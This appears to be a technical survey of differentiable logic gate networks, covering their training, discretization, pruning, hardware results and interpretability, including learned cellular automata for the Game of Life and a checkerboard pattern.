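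Petersen and colleagues counted the gates in each layer of a CIFAR-10 network with four layers of 12,000 nodes. AND, OR and their inverses were especially common in the first layer. The second and third layers had more pass-through gates and inverters, which let the network carry a simple relationship forward without adding to it. XOR and XNOR were the most frequent gates in the last layer. Constants were rare in the first three layers and absent from the last.

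The last layer is hard for a person to interpret. Turning on an input to an AND gate can only turn the output on or leave it unchanged. But the effect of an XOR input reverses whenever the other input changes, so a reader can't describe either input as evidence for or against a class without knowing the other's value.

### Trees of gates as image filters

Random wiring ignores the positions of the pixels. *Convolutional Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (Petersen, Kuehne and colleagues, 2024) addressed this by sliding small trees of gates across the image, like the filters of a convolutional network. Each tree reads eight bits from a 3×3 window. Four gates combine the bits in pairs, two more combine those results, and a seventh produces the output. The same seven gates apply at every position, so a tree that detects an edge in one part of the image can detect it anywhere else.

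An OR gate then combines the outputs from each two-by-two block of neighbouring positions, so its output is 1 if the pattern occurs anywhere in the block. The ORs make 1s more common, and in an untrained network the average activation after pooling was 66.5%. Training soon brought it back to about half, without any explicit penalty.

The CIFAR-10 networks have 15 layers of trainable gates, and the 2022 method of starting from random values doesn't work at that depth. Each gate shrinks the gradient to between a tenth and a fifth of its size, so at most 3 × 10^−11 of it would remain after 15 gates. The 2024 networks start with a parameter of 5 for the pass-through gate a and 0 for the other 15 gate types, which gives the pass-through gate a probability of about 90%. The other gate types have equal probabilities and cancel in pairs, leaving a slope of 0.90 with respect to a. About a fifth of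 the gradient then remains after 15 gates. Going back to random starting values lowered one network's accuracy from 84.99% to 76.18%.

If training does not find a more useful gate for a node, the node remains a pass-through, which in hardware is a wire. Synthesis removes these nodes, unconnected nodes, and other redundant logic. It reduced the large MNIST network from 3,216,128 gates to 697,758.

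The table compares some of the CIFAR-10 results with binarized networks. LogicTreeNet is the paper's name for its own networks.

| Network | Gates | Accuracy | FPGA time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 gate network, largest | 5.12 million | 62.14% | – |
| LogicTreeNet-M | 3.08 million | 71.01% | 9 ns |
| LogicTreeNet-B | 16.0 million | 80.17% | 24 ns |
| FINN (binarized) | 901 million | 80.10% | 45,600 ns |
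| LogicTreeNet-G | 61.0 million | 86.29% | – |
| XNOR-Net (binarized) | 1,780 million | 86.28% | – |
| FBNA (binarized) | 5,540 million | 88.61% | 1,920,000 ns |

On MNIST, the smallest version scored 98.46% and took 4 nanoseconds, compared with 641 nanoseconds for FINN on the same model of FPGA. Petersen and colleagues attribute the difference in size to the number of gates that arithmetic requires. A binarized network needs about eight gates to multiply two bits and add the result to a running count, and the weight involved has only two possible values, while a single learned gate can be any of 16 logic operations.

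The three most accurate CIFAR-10 networks, including the one that reached 86.29%, relied on more than raw pixels and labels. During training, a conventional neural network supplied target scores for each class. Their inputs also pass through hand-designed edge and curvature detectors. Petersen and colleagues say that they converted these detectors into gates and included them in the totals, but *Learning Compact Boolean Networks* (Wang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) describes them as floating-point layers and excludes the larger models from its comparison for that reason.

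### What discretization costs

In the 2022 experiments, most nodes settled on one gate, and discretization lowered MNIST accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points. Deeper networks on harder data can lose more. In *Mind the Gap* (2025), Yousefi, Plesner and colleagues trained a 12-layer network on CIFAR-10 for 48 GPU hours and found that 49.81% of its nodes were still about as far from settling on one gate as untrained nodes. They report accuracy losses of around three percentage points, with larger losses in deeper networks. The 2024 paper reported hardly any loss from discretization late in training. These findings are compatible because the 12-layer network was still improving when the 48 hours ran out.

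Yousefi and colleagues make training resemble the finished circuit. At each step, the program adds random noise to a node's 16 parameters and uses only the gate with the highest total. The noise has a Gumbel distribution, so each gate is chosen with its softmax probability. The gradient still comes from a mixture of gates, using the same straight-through trick that LogicNets uses for rounding. They also show that the noise favours flat regions of the loss, where small changes in the parameters do little harm. The method cut the gap by 98%, left no undecided nodes, and reached the ordinary network's best accuracy 4.5 times sooner.

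Wang and colleagues discretize the network in stages instead. Once the first layer's gate probabilities stop changing, the program fixes that layer's gates and continues training the later layers on its binary outputs. It then does the same for the next layer. In their CIFAR-10 tests, this gave better accuracy than Gumbel noise, and training ran 1.8 times faster once four layers were fixed. Fixing every layer early was worse, probably because the network had too little left to adjust.

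Even a well-trained node can discretize to the wrong gate. *Light Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (Rüttgers, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a node with probability 0.4 for a, 0.3 for b and 0.3 for OR.

| Inputs a, b | Mixture | Most probable gate (a) | OR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 0.7 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The mixture behaves most like OR, but the standard rule picks a because it has the highest individual probability, 0.4. On the second row, b and OR both output 1 and have a combined probability of 0.6, but each has a probability of only 0.3.

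High confidence at every node doesn't solve the problem either. Take a chain of 100 nodes, each with a 97% probability of passing its input on and a 3% probability of outputting a constant 1. Given an input of 0, the chain outputs 0.95 before discretization. After discretization, every node is a wire and the chain outputs 0. Gerlach (2026) proved more generally, in *Task-Aware Discretization of Differentiable Logic Gate Networks*, that gate probabilities can come arbitrarily close to certainty in an optimally trained network while the discretized circuit stays worse than the best available one by a fixed amount.

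In experiments on CIFAR-10, Gerlach found that a node's confidence was a poor predictor of how much harm fixing its gate would do. An estimate based on the gradient of the network's error predicted this much better when used only to assess the most probable gate. Using the estimate to choose among all 16 gates often made the results worse, because it is accurate only for small changes in the node's output.

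### Four numbers instead of sixteen

The example with OR points to a simpler way of describing a node. A two-input gate is a truth table with four entries, so four trainable numbers are enough. If w₀₁ is the entry for a = 0 and b = 1, and so on, the node outputs

(1 − a)(1 − b)w₀₀ + (1 − a)b·w₀₁ + a(1 − b)w₁₀ + ab·w₁₁.

Each entry lies between 0 and 1 during training, and discretization rounds it to the nearer of the two. For the node above, the entries are 0, 0.6, 0.7 and 1, which round to 0, 1, 1 and 1, the truth table of OR.

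Rüttgers and colleagues argue that the 16-parameter version also causes much of the difficulty in training deep networks. Every gate has an inverse with the opposite slope, so if both start with similar probabilities, their contributions to the gradient cancel. In their tests, the gradient fell to about 10^−34 over 40 layers. The four-number version reduces this problem but still needs starting values that favour the pass-through gate. On a CIFAR-10 network, it used a quarter of the memory and converged in 8.5 times fewer steps. Accuracy on CIFAR-100 stayed about the same or improved.

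The reduction is far greater for gates with more inputs. A three-input gate has 256 possible functions but only eight table entries. A six-input gate, the size of an FPGA's lookup table, needs only 64 entries. *WARP Logic Neural Networks* (2026) treats the original method as practical only for gates with very few inputs.

### Better wiring and more width

Random wiring wastes gates, because a gate with two unhelpful inputs can't compute much of use, so some methods learn the wiring as well. One is the differentiable logic network (DLN), which according to *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks* (2026) also learns the thresholds that turn continuous measurements into bits. But giving every possible connection its own weight takes a lot of memory. Wang and colleagues calculate that a single layer of a medium-sized 2024 network could need more than 3,400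 gigabytes.

They avoid this by giving each node 16 candidates, each of which combines a gate with its own pair of inputs. When one candidate's probability reaches 95%, the program replaces the other 15 with random new ones. If no candidate stands out, it replaces all 16. With this method, a CIFAR-10 network of 512,000 nodes reached 62.84% accuracy, slightly more than a randomly wired network of 1.28 million nodes. In image filters, a single gate can replace the seven-gate tree because training can test many pairs of pixels for that gate before selecting one.

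The resulting circuits are the best small ones so far. One reached 99.38% accuracy on MNIST with 251,000 gates, taking 6.48 nanoseconds per image, and another reached 72.56% on CIFAR-10 with 1.08 million gates. Wang and colleagues report using up to 47 times fewer gates than the large MNIST network of 2024, but they compared against their own rebuild of that network, which has 11.8 million nodes. The 2024 paper gives a count of 3,216,128 gates, which matches its layer sizes exactly if the network is a quarter as wide as its table of settings lists, so the table probably contains a misprint. The original network had 697,758 gates left after synthesis, and the new circuits use roughly three to five times fewer than that.

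Making gate networks wider helps less than one would hope. In *Overcoming Kernel Redundancy for Scaling Logic Gate Networks*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared the trees in a convolutional network gate by gate and counted the truth-table entries on which they differed. The average difference fell from 3.05 to 1.86 as the network grew from 128 trees to 512, so many of the added trees were near copies. They then divided the trees' first gates into groups and added a small circuit that selects one group for each image. This raised CIFAR-10 accuracy from 68.56% to 70.28% at the same total width. A selector with random, untrained gates reached 69.35%, so nearly half of the gain came without training the selector.

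Adding layers brought no further improvement. *On the Depth Scalability of Logic Gate Networks* (2026) addresses this by giving every gate direct access to the original input. Conventional deep networks use skip connections for a similar purpose, but these add two values, and the sum of two bits may not fit in a single bit.

### More classes, and translation

Giving every class its own group of output gates could become unwieldy with hundreds of classes. Brändle, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested this in *From MNIST to ImageNet*, using artificial data with up to 2,000 classes. Each class had between 5 and 40 fixed input bits, and the rest were random. With a suitable temperature, a gate network with 256,000 nodes per layer still beat a conventional network at 2,000 classes, where each class had only 32 output gates. The final count was therefore not the bottleneck on this easy task.

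On ImageNet images shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, the gate network performed nearly as well as the conventional one with up to 100 classes, but did worse with more. Doubling the width made no significant difference. Brändle and colleagues suggest that the outputs depend on too little of the image. Each gate has two inputs, so after six layers an output can depend on at most 2^6 = 64 of an image's 9,216 bits. That is 0.7% of the input, compared with about 8% in the artificial data.

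Bührer and colleagues built a recurrent version in 2025, which carries information from one step of a sequence to the next, and tested it on German-to-English translation. Rüttgers and colleagues summarize it as performing comparably to recurrent and Transformer-based models with 20,000 times fewer logic operations, while Brändle and colleagues mention only parity with a GRU, an older kind of recurrent network. Matching a small baseline doesn't show that the translations were good. Park and colleagues still consider it a challenge to scale this approach to the size of large language models.

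### Putting the gates on a chip

A custom chip can implement the learned gates directly, without an FPGA's lookup tables, but the gates then differ in area. Fieldhouse and Tang (2026), in *Silicon Aware Neural Networks*, used a 130-nanometre process in which a NAND gate takes up 7.6 square micrometres and an XOR gate 15.2. During training, they penalized the expected area of each node, calculated from its gate probabilities. This reduced the area of an MNIST circuit by 35% and its accuracy from 98.04% to 97.66%. On CIFAR-10, the area fell by 25% and the accuracy from 60.07% to 58.82%.

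The average area per node in the MNIST circuit was 6.1 square micrometres. Only constants and inverters are smaller, at 5.7, and the next smallest gates take up 7.6. If the average describes the finished circuit, at least 79% of the nodes must be constants or inverters, and a synthesis tool could remove most of them. The penalty is lower for an inverter than for a pass-through gate, because it counts the pass-through gate as a buffer rather than a wire.

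For the chip layout, Fieldhouse and Tang used 18 layers of 4,000 nodes because wider layers needed more wiring than the process allowed. In simulation, the circuit classified 41.8 million images a second with 97% accuracy and used 84 milliwatts. Nobody had manufactured it at that point.

### Why a vote is hard to read

A single output gate in the six-layer MNIST network depends on at most 64 pixels through at most 63 gates, so it could be written out by hand as a formula. But each digit has 6,400 output gates. The network labels an image as a 7 when more gates output 1 for 7 than for any other digit, and that lead may come from hundreds of unrelated formulas.

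Combining them into one formula makes the problem worse. Two-level form was already unwieldy for a majority of 15 bits, and here the circuit has to compare ten counts, each of up to 6,400 bits. Adders are far more compact, but counting votes still takes about 45% of the circuit in the large MNIST network of 2024. The network has 81,920 output gates, and counting takes about seven gates for each, or some 573,000 in all. Adding the 697,758 gates left after synthesis gives the paper's total of 1.27 million.

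A useful explanation would have to identify what the outputs voting for a class have in common, for example that several hundred of them respond to a horizontal stroke near the top. Petersen and colleagues describe each output as a different piece of evidence for its class, but they count gate types and don't examine what individual outputs detect. Smaller groups of outputs might make this easier. On the artificial data, Brändle and colleagues found that changing the number of outputs from 16,000 to 256,000 had little effect on accuracy. Some tasks need no vote because the output bits are the answer, as in the learned cellular automaton that draws a checkerboard.

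## How many gates can be removed from a learned gate network

Gradient descent trains a gate network with a fixed number of nodes, whether or not the task requires them all. In the large MNIST network of 2024, synthesis removed 78% of the gates without changing the function. Such a figure can combine three kinds of saving. Some nodes only pass on or invert a bit, so they are wires counted as gates. Some have no effect on the output, either because their output is unused or because it is always the same value. The rest are duplicates, where two parts of the circuit compute the same thing. Someone studying what the network learned would care mostly about the duplicates.

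### Pruning by proof and pruning by data

A program can prove that deleting a gate never changes the output, or it can check only that the deletion makes no difference on the training data.

Suppose one node computes ab and another computes b(a + b′). The second expands to ab + bb′, and bb′ is always 0, so the two nodes have the same output for every input. The program can delete either one and connect the nodes that used its output to the other. A node that computes ab·a′ is always 0, so the program can replace it with a constant. Neither change affects the network's output, and SAT sweeping makes the same kinds of replacement in ordinary logic synthesis.

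Data-based pruning records each node's output on every training example and merges nodes whose outputs all match, without proving that the nodes are equivalent on all inputs. For example, a three-gate circuit is meant to output 1 when a is 1 and b and c differ. One gate computes ab, another computes ac, and the third outputs the XOR of the two. Suppose b and c are equal in all the training data. When a is 0, every gate outputs 0, so only the four truth-table rows where a is 1 matter.

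| a, b, c | In the training data? | ab | ac | Output | Output after merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | yes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0, 1 | no | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | no | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | yes | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The records for ab and ac match, so the program merges the two gates. The XOR of a bit with itself is always 0, so the rest of the circuit disappears too. Accuracy on the training data stays the same, but the circuit can no longer detect mismatches. A test set from the same source would probably not reveal the change either. A SAT solver would have found the input 101, where the two gates differ, and the program would have kept both.

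### Pruning a CIFAR-10 network

In *Scalable Interconnect Learning in Boolean Networks*, Kresse, Yu and Lampert (2025) tried both kinds of pruning on networks with three layers of 12,000 two-input gates. They learned the wiring of the first one, two or three layers and left any other wiring random. They first deleted gates whose outputs were unused, then looked for equivalent gates within each layer, simplifying the formulas so that the SAT solver had to compare only plausible pairs. Each row of the table shows one training run.

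| Layers with learned wiring | Test accuracy | Gates after deleting unread ones | Gates after merging equivalent ones | Share merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 32,058 | 31,897 | 0.5% |
| 2 | 56.6% | 33,575 | 31,774 | 5.4% |
| 3 | 55.6% | 35,514 | 31,436 | 11.5% |

In the first row, nearly all the deleted gates were unread. If the random wiring picks each input independently, about 3,750 of the 36,000 gates would have no path to the output by chance, which is close to the 3,942 that the program deleted. When training chose all the wiring, almost no gates were unread, but many more were copies of each other. The final gate count was about the same in all three cases.

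Kresse and colleagues take the 0.5% as a sign that training already avoids redundant logic, but the network's wiring could explain it instead. Two gates that depend on different input bits can't be equivalent, and with random wiring in the upper layers, two gates seldom depend on the same bits. Gates connected to neighbouring pixels may give the same output on almost every photograph and still count as different.

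The proof also covers inputs that no image can produce. Ten bits record whether each colour value exceeds each of ten thresholds, so only 11 of the 1,024 combinations can occur. A program that treated the other 1,013 as don't-cares might merge more gates without changing the answer for any real image.

Kresse and colleagues compared two rules for pruning gates using data. One replaces a gate with a constant if its output is the same on, say, 95% of the training images. The other merges two gates if the correlation between their outputs is above a chosen level, even if they don't always agree. Merging preserved accuracy better. It cut a network of 9,000 gates to about 4,500, and the result was as accurate as a network trained with 4,500 gates from the start.

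So the pruned network lost whatever accuracy the extra 4,500 gates had provided. Training a large network and pruning it took more computation than training a small one and did not produce a better small circuit.

### Wires that count as gates

Wang and colleagues report how many nodes each network has and how many operations remain after a simple clean-up. The clean-up deletes constants, pass-through gates, nodes with no path to the output, and inverters, whose effect the next gate can absorb by changing its type. It removed between 37% and 54% of the nodes in their own networks and in their rebuilds of earlier ones. A CIFAR-10 network of the 2022 type, for example, went from 1.28 million nodes to 780,000 operations. The paper doesn't break down the reduction by kind of node.

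Much of this saving would exist without any training. Six of the 16 gate types are constants, pass-throughs or inverters, so removing these types alone would cut 37.5% of the nodes from a network with randomly chosen gates. The rebuilt 2022 networks, which start from random gates, lost 39% to 44%.

The mix of gates depends on the training method. Petersen and colleagues found few constant gates in their network with fixed wiring. *Fully Trainable Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks and Lookup Table Networks* reports that when training also chose the wiring, constant gates were the most common type in every layer except the last. Constant gates pass on no information from earlier layers, and excluding them from the hidden layers helped networks with more than four layers keep their accuracy.

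In the last layer, a gate that always outputs 1 adds the same amount to its class's score for every input. Yousefi and colleagues found several of these gates in almost every class and point out that they could be pruned. For example, if every class has at least five, deleting five from each leaves the ranking of the classes unchanged.

Even after clean-up, the gate count is a poor guide to hardware size. Wang and colleagues synthesized their networks for an FPGA and measured the circuits in megabytes.

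| MNIST network | Accuracy | Operations | Circuit size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, medium | 99.38% | 251,000 | 63.6 MB |
| Rebuilt 2024 network, medium | 98.96% | 427,000 | 34.6 MB |
| Rebuilt 2024 network, large | 99.33% | 6,200,000 | 484.6 MB |

The new network has 24 times fewer operations than the large rebuilt one, but its circuit is only 7.6 times smaller, so each operation takes up about three times as much circuitry. Wang and colleagues don't investigate why. The older networks consist of small trees of gates, which may fit neatly into lookup tables or leave more for Vivado to simplify.

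### Learning the wiring

Pruning removes bad connections after training, but a network can also learn better ones during training. *LILogic Net* (Fojcik, Zioma and Armaitis, 2025) gives each gate input several candidate connections. Each candidate has a learned weight, and the finished circuit keeps only the one with the highest weight. The number of candidates made a large difference for a single layer of 8,000 gates on MNIST.

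| Candidates per gate input | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 (fixed random wiring) | 91.48% |
| 8 | 97.17% |
| 32 | 98.15% |
| All 784 pixels | 98.45% |

*Fully Trainable Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks and Lookup Table Networks* reports the same 98.45% for one layer of 8,000 gates trained with a similar method. Two such layers reached 98.92%, and two layers of 2,000 six-input lookup tables reached 98.88%.

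Both papers compare these 8,000 gates with the 384,000 in the 2022 network, a 48-fold reduction. But Fojcik and colleagues trained on ten distorted copies of each digit, while the 2022 network was trained without them. In their own tests with the distorted copies, fixed wiring reached 98.52% with 128,000 gates. Learned wiring therefore accounts for at most a 16-fold reduction, which is still large.

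The 8,000 gates are also the smaller part of the circuit. On an FPGA they take 3,491 LUTs, and counting their votes takes another 10,585. On Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small clothing images, 8,000 gates with learned wiring did slightly better than 48,000 with fixed wiring. That is a sixfold reduction in gates, but with vote counting included, the number of LUTs falls only by a factor of 1.6, from 22,710 to 14,321.

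Synthesis can remove few gates from these single-layer networks. Every gate's output is counted directly in the vote, so no output goes unused. When Fojcik and colleagues mapped the gates onto generic four-input lookup tables, the 8,000 MNIST gates needed 7,047 tables, and 8,000 gates trained on CIFAR-10 needed 7,834. If each remaining gate takes one table, about 12% of the MNIST gates and about 2% of the CIFAR-10 gates were wires, constants or duplicates.

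On CIFAR-10, Kresse and colleagues found that learning only the first layer's wiring raised the accuracy of their 36,000-gate network from 49.8% to 55.9%. They kept eight candidate connections per input and regularly replaced the weakest four, which took about 1.5 megabytes of memory instead of the 3 gigabytes needed to store a weight for every connection. Learning the wiring of all three layers made the wider networks overfit, so their accuracy kept rising on the training images but fell on the test images.

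### Similar filters and repeated votes

Wide networks may also learn the same thing many times. In the convolutional networks that Park and colleagues compared, the trees of gates became more alike as the networks got wider, until they differed on average in 1.86 of their 28 truth-table entries, compared with 14 for trees with random gates.

A low score doesn't prove that the trees duplicate each other's work, because the measure compares gate types and ignores wiring. Two trees with the same gates count as identical even if they take different inputs. If the gates started as pass-throughs, as in the 2024 networks that Park and colleagues build on, a low score could also mean that many of them never changed. The redundant gates would then be acting as wires rather than repeating computation.

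They also ran a more informative experiment, comparing two versions of their network. In one, each group of trees had its own gates at every level. In the other, the groups shared all gates after the first level. Sharing reduced the affected layer's parameters by 21% to 32% and lowered accuracy by only 0.03 to 0.15 percentage points. The groups evidently didn't need separate later gates, though this doesn't show that those gates had computed identical functions.

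Repetition among the output gates has a clearer cause. Brändle and colleagues report that redundancy depends on the temperature, the constant that divides each class's vote count during training. At a temperature of 1, a lead of five votes gives one class odds of about 150 to 1 over another. At a temperature of 100, the same odds require a lead of 500 votes. Training at a high temperature therefore favors networks with hundreds of output gates that agree.

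### How much comes from each source

None of these studies measures all three kinds of saving separately.

| Study | Wires and inverters | Gates with no effect | Duplicate computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kresse and colleagues | not given | 1–11% of gates unread | 0.5–11.5% of the remaining gates |
| Wang and colleagues | 37–54% of nodes, including gates with no effect | not given separately | not measured |
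| Fojcik and colleagues, one layer | about 2–12% for all three kinds | not given separately | not given separately |
| *Fully Trainable Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks and Lookup Table Networks* | not given | constants most common in all layers but the last | not measured |
| Park and colleagues | not given | not given | trees more alike in wider networks, no count of duplicates |

Kresse and colleagues made the only direct count of exact duplicates, and they found few unless training also chose the wiring of the deeper layers. *How to Turn an Attention Neural Network into an Interpretable Hard-Logic Predicate Circuit* (2026) reports a similar result for a different kind of network. It converts language models, including the small DistilGPT2, into logic circuits and minimizes them exactly. Almost all of the reduction came from deleting internal states that the circuit could never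 produce, and hardly any from merging states that behave alike.

Approximate duplicates may be much more common than exact ones. Gates that agree on 99% of images are nearly redundant in practice, but a method that merges only provably equivalent gates will not merge them.

### What remains for MNIST and CIFAR-10

The smallest circuits in these papers give an upper limit on the number of gates each task needs.

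| Task | Accuracy | Gates | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 97.25% | 2,000 | Fojcik and colleagues |
| MNIST | 98.45% | 8,000 | Fojcik and colleagues |
| MNIST | 98.92% | 16,000 | *Fully Trainable Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks and Lookup Table Networks* |
| MNIST | 99.31% | 130,000 | Wang and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | 55.1% | 8,000 | Fojcik and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | 62.7% | 85,200 | Wang and colleagues |
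| CIFAR-10 | 67.1% | 163,000 | Wang and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | 72.6% | 1,080,000 | Wang and colleagues |

The gate counts from Wang and colleagues were taken after clean-up, and the others before it. None includes the gates that count the votes. Classifying the last few images correctly takes by far the most gates. Raising accuracy on MNIST from 98.45% to 99.31% takes about 16 times as many.

The papers behind this table don't examine what the reduced circuits compute. The single-layer MNIST network would be a good one to examine first, because it is much simpler than you would expect from its 8,000 gates. The real-valued formula for any two-input gate is a constant plus multiples of the two inputs and of their product. For XOR, it is a + b − 2ab. Fojcik and colleagues use this form to speed up training and mention that it makes each gate easier to interpret.

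It also simplifies the whole network. The score for a digit is the sum of 800 gate outputs, so it reduces to one constant, one whole-number weight for each pixel, and weights for at most 800 pairs of pixels. A person could plot the pixel weights as an image and see which areas count for or against a 7. The pair weights would be harder to understand because there could be up to 8,000 of them across the ten digits.

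Circuits can be far smaller when their inputs already mean something. *GateWatch* (Spanioli and David, 2026) builds classifiers that monitor a language model while it runs. Their inputs are features that a sparse autoencoder extracts from the model's internal activations, and many of these features have a short description in words. A circuit might output 1 if either of two features is active and a third is not. Across 24 tasks, the circuits used 3.5 gates on average and reached 80.49% accuracy, compared with 81.66% for a classifier that used all 16,000 features of one layer.

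One of the three methods applies logic synthesis to a trained classifier. The program rounds the classifier's weights, converts the classifier into gates, and then tries replacing each gate's output with 0, 1 or one of the gate's own inputs. It keeps the replacements that reduce accuracy the least on held-out examples and runs synthesis again. In one example, setting a single gate's output to 1 cut the circuit from seven gates to one. This pruning can change the function the circuit computes, because it selects replacements by their accuracy on data.

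That method gave the best circuit on 8 of the 24 tasks. A direct search for short formulas was best on 12, and a trained gate network on the other 4. Spanioli and David report that the short rules also revealed shortcuts in the datasets that would be hard to spot in an ordinary classifier. But formulas of up to five gates were 7.64 percentage points less accurate than the larger classifier when restricted to the same layer and final token. A reader who understands the gates also still depends on the descriptions of the features, some of which have no clear meaning.

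## Learned cellular automata: circuits small enough to read

GateWatch's rules are short because their inputs are already concepts. A gate network that works on raw bits can also become small enough to read if the task follows a simple rule. The best-known example is a cellular automaton, a grid of cells in which the same rule determines each cell's next state using only its current state and its neighbours'. In *Differentiable Logic Cellular Automata* (2025), Miotti, Niklasson and colleagues at Google trained gate networks to act as that rule.

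### One circuit for every cell

Each cell stores between 1 and 128 bits, depending on the task, and updates them in two stages. First, several small trees of gates combine the cell's bits with those of its eight neighbours. A typical tree has layers of eight, four, two and one gates, and it processes each stored bit separately. A larger gate network then computes the new bits from the trees' outputs and the cell's current bits. The wiring is fixed and the gates are learned by gradient descent, as in the networks of Petersen and colleagues.

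For the picture tasks, the program runs the grid for 12 to 30 steps and compares only the final picture with the target, so training doesn't specify what the intermediate ones should look like.

| Task | Bits per cell | Gates in the network | Active gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game of Life | 1 | 3,199 | 336 |
| Checkerboard | 8 | about 3,000 | 22 |
| Outline of a lizard | 128 | about 4,500 | 577 |
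| Coloured diagonal stripes | 64 | about 4,600 | 465 |

An active gate here is any gate that isn't a pass-through. The last three totals are sums of the layer sizes in the paper, and they are approximate, since the same sum for the Game of Life gives only 2,415.

Miotti and colleagues suggest that the number of active gates increases with the pattern's complexity. Three pictures are weak evidence for that, especially as the networks differ in size and memory. The counts may also include gates that don't affect the output. On the checkerboard, 17 of the 22 active gates had no path to the output, and the paper doesn't report removing such gates for the other tasks. The lizard is 20 by 20 pixels, so a plain bitmap of it takes 400 bits, which is fewer than the number of gates in the circuit that draws it.

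### Three circuits for the Game of Life

In John Conway's Game of Life, a cell is alive in the next step if exactly three of its neighbours are alive now, or if exactly two are and the cell is already alive. The rule has nine input bits, so its truth table has 512 rows, and the training data contained all of them. The network learned every row correctly, so it must work on a grid of any size. Gliders and other familiar shapes from the game appeared.

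Its 336 gates are far more than the rule needs. According to the online discussion *Compiling a neural net to C for a speedup*, a programmer called isaacimagine replicated the experiment and got about 300 gates, and also built a circuit by hand with 42. An ordinary C compiler removed another 36% of the lines in the program generated from the learned circuit.

Two-level minimization does worse than training. *The Game of Life Challenge*, an undated page at MIT, reports a 1,091-gate circuit from Espresso and invites readers to beat it. The count can be reconstructed. There are 56 ways to choose three living neighbours out of eight and 28 ways to choose two, and each needs its own product, for a total of 84. Each product has eight terms, so the products take 588 AND gates, and joining them takes 83 OR gates. Each product contains five inverted inputs, which adds 420 inverters if none are shared.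 The total is 1,091 gates, or 671 if inverters are free.

The same function can therefore take 671, 336 or 42 gates. The sentence about two or three living neighbours is much easier to use than even the 42-gate circuit. The sentence relies on counting, and a reader of any of the three circuits would have to discover that the gates are counting something.

### How a few gates draw a checkerboard

The checkerboard has squares of 2 by 2 pixels on a grid of 16 by 16 cells. Every cell starts with random bits, and the pattern has to appear within 20 steps. After Miotti and colleagues removed the gates with no path to the output, five gates were left. The circuit diagram that LessWrong readers discussed has six, but one is an AND gate that changes nothing. An AND gate is redundant if both inputs carry the same signal, because xx = x, or if one input implies the other, as in x(x + y) = x.

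The paper presents the five gates as a diagram and doesn't explain step by step how they produce the pattern. A rule built by hand, with only three gates, shows one way it can be done. (It isn't the learned circuit.) Give each cell two bits p and q for the columns, two bits u and v for the rows, and a bit for its colour. At every step, a cell computes

- new p = the inverse of q in the cell to the left
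- new q = p in the cell to the left
- new u = the inverse of v in the cell below
- new v = u in the cell below
- new colour = p XOR u.

The rule needs two inverters and one XOR gate, and everything else is wiring. Once the bits have settled, q equals the left neighbour's p, so it can be eliminated, leaving p as the inverse of p two columns to the left. If cells beyond the edge count as 0, p is 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0 from left to right. The bit u follows the same pattern from bottom to top. So p forms vertical stripes two cells wide, u forms horizontal ones, and their XOR is a checkerboard.

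The first column is correct after one step because it depends only on the edge. The second is correct after two steps, and so on, which pushes the random starting bits out towards the top right. The colour takes one extra step, so the whole grid takes 17 steps. A grid of 64 by 64 cells would need 65.

The learned circuit behaves much like the hand-made rule, and its pattern also spreads from the bottom left to the top right. It worked on a grid four times larger in each direction when Miotti and colleagues ran it for four times as many steps. It also reached the target when only a random 60% of the cells updated at each step. In the hand-made rule, skipping updates only slows the process, because each column settles once the column before it has settled.

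The learned circuit and the hand-made rule probably differ in how they handle damage. Both restore the pattern when disabled cells start working again. But if a block of cells stays dead under the hand-made rule, the stripes to its right restart at the block as if it were an edge, usually out of line with the rest. The learned circuit kept its pattern intact around dead cells, so unless the dead block happened to line up with the stripes, its five gates must do something that the hand-made rule's three don't. A second circuit, trained with random updates from the start, made fewer errors when a different block of 10 by 10 cells failed at every step.

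### When the rule explains the picture

A person can predict the final pattern, the time it takes to form and the effect of a dead cell from the three-gate rule alone. The bits that carry the stripes flow in only one direction, so the person can work out the columns one after another.

In the Game of Life, each cell affects its neighbours and they affect it in turn. The rule is just as short, but gliders appear nowhere in it, and people discovered them by running the game. No general shortcut can replace running it. The Game of Life can simulate any computer, so no procedure can decide for every starting pattern on an infinite grid whether it will eventually die out.

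A person can therefore understand what a circuit does in one step and still be unable to follow it over a hundred. Of the four tasks, only the checkerboard produced a circuit that a person could take in at a glance. Miotti and colleagues call their circuits a first step towards interpretable structures, but they don't describe how the lizard's 577 gates store its outline. They also report that training on harder patterns is numerically unstable and needs a lot of tuning.

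### The debate on LessWrong

The checkerboard circuit impressed cbiddulph, a user of LessWrong, a forum where many people who work on AI safety discuss ideas. In a post, cbiddulph argued that a person could probably also analyze an ordinary neural network trained on the same task, but that it would take longer and leave some doubt about whether the unexplained parts did anything more. With gates, a person could in principle understand everything. The user proposed training gate networks to imitate small neural networks (distillation), or finding parts of a large network that suit this treatment and converting only those.

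Another user replied that logic gate networks are not much more interpretable than neural networks, because useful ones have millions of nodes. Either kind has to be described at a higher level. The image classifiers of Petersen and colleagues are that large, and nobody has explained one of them.

Converting a neural network to gates does not guarantee that nothing is left unexplained. The network's weights already describe completely and exactly what it computes, but a person's short summary of them leaves things out, and so would a short summary of a million gates. The advantage of gates is that a SAT solver can search for an input on which the summary is wrong, if the summary is precise enough to write as a circuit. But a gate network distilled from a neural network may disagree with the original on inputs that nobody tested. *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable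 Logic Networks* has since taken up distillation into logic.

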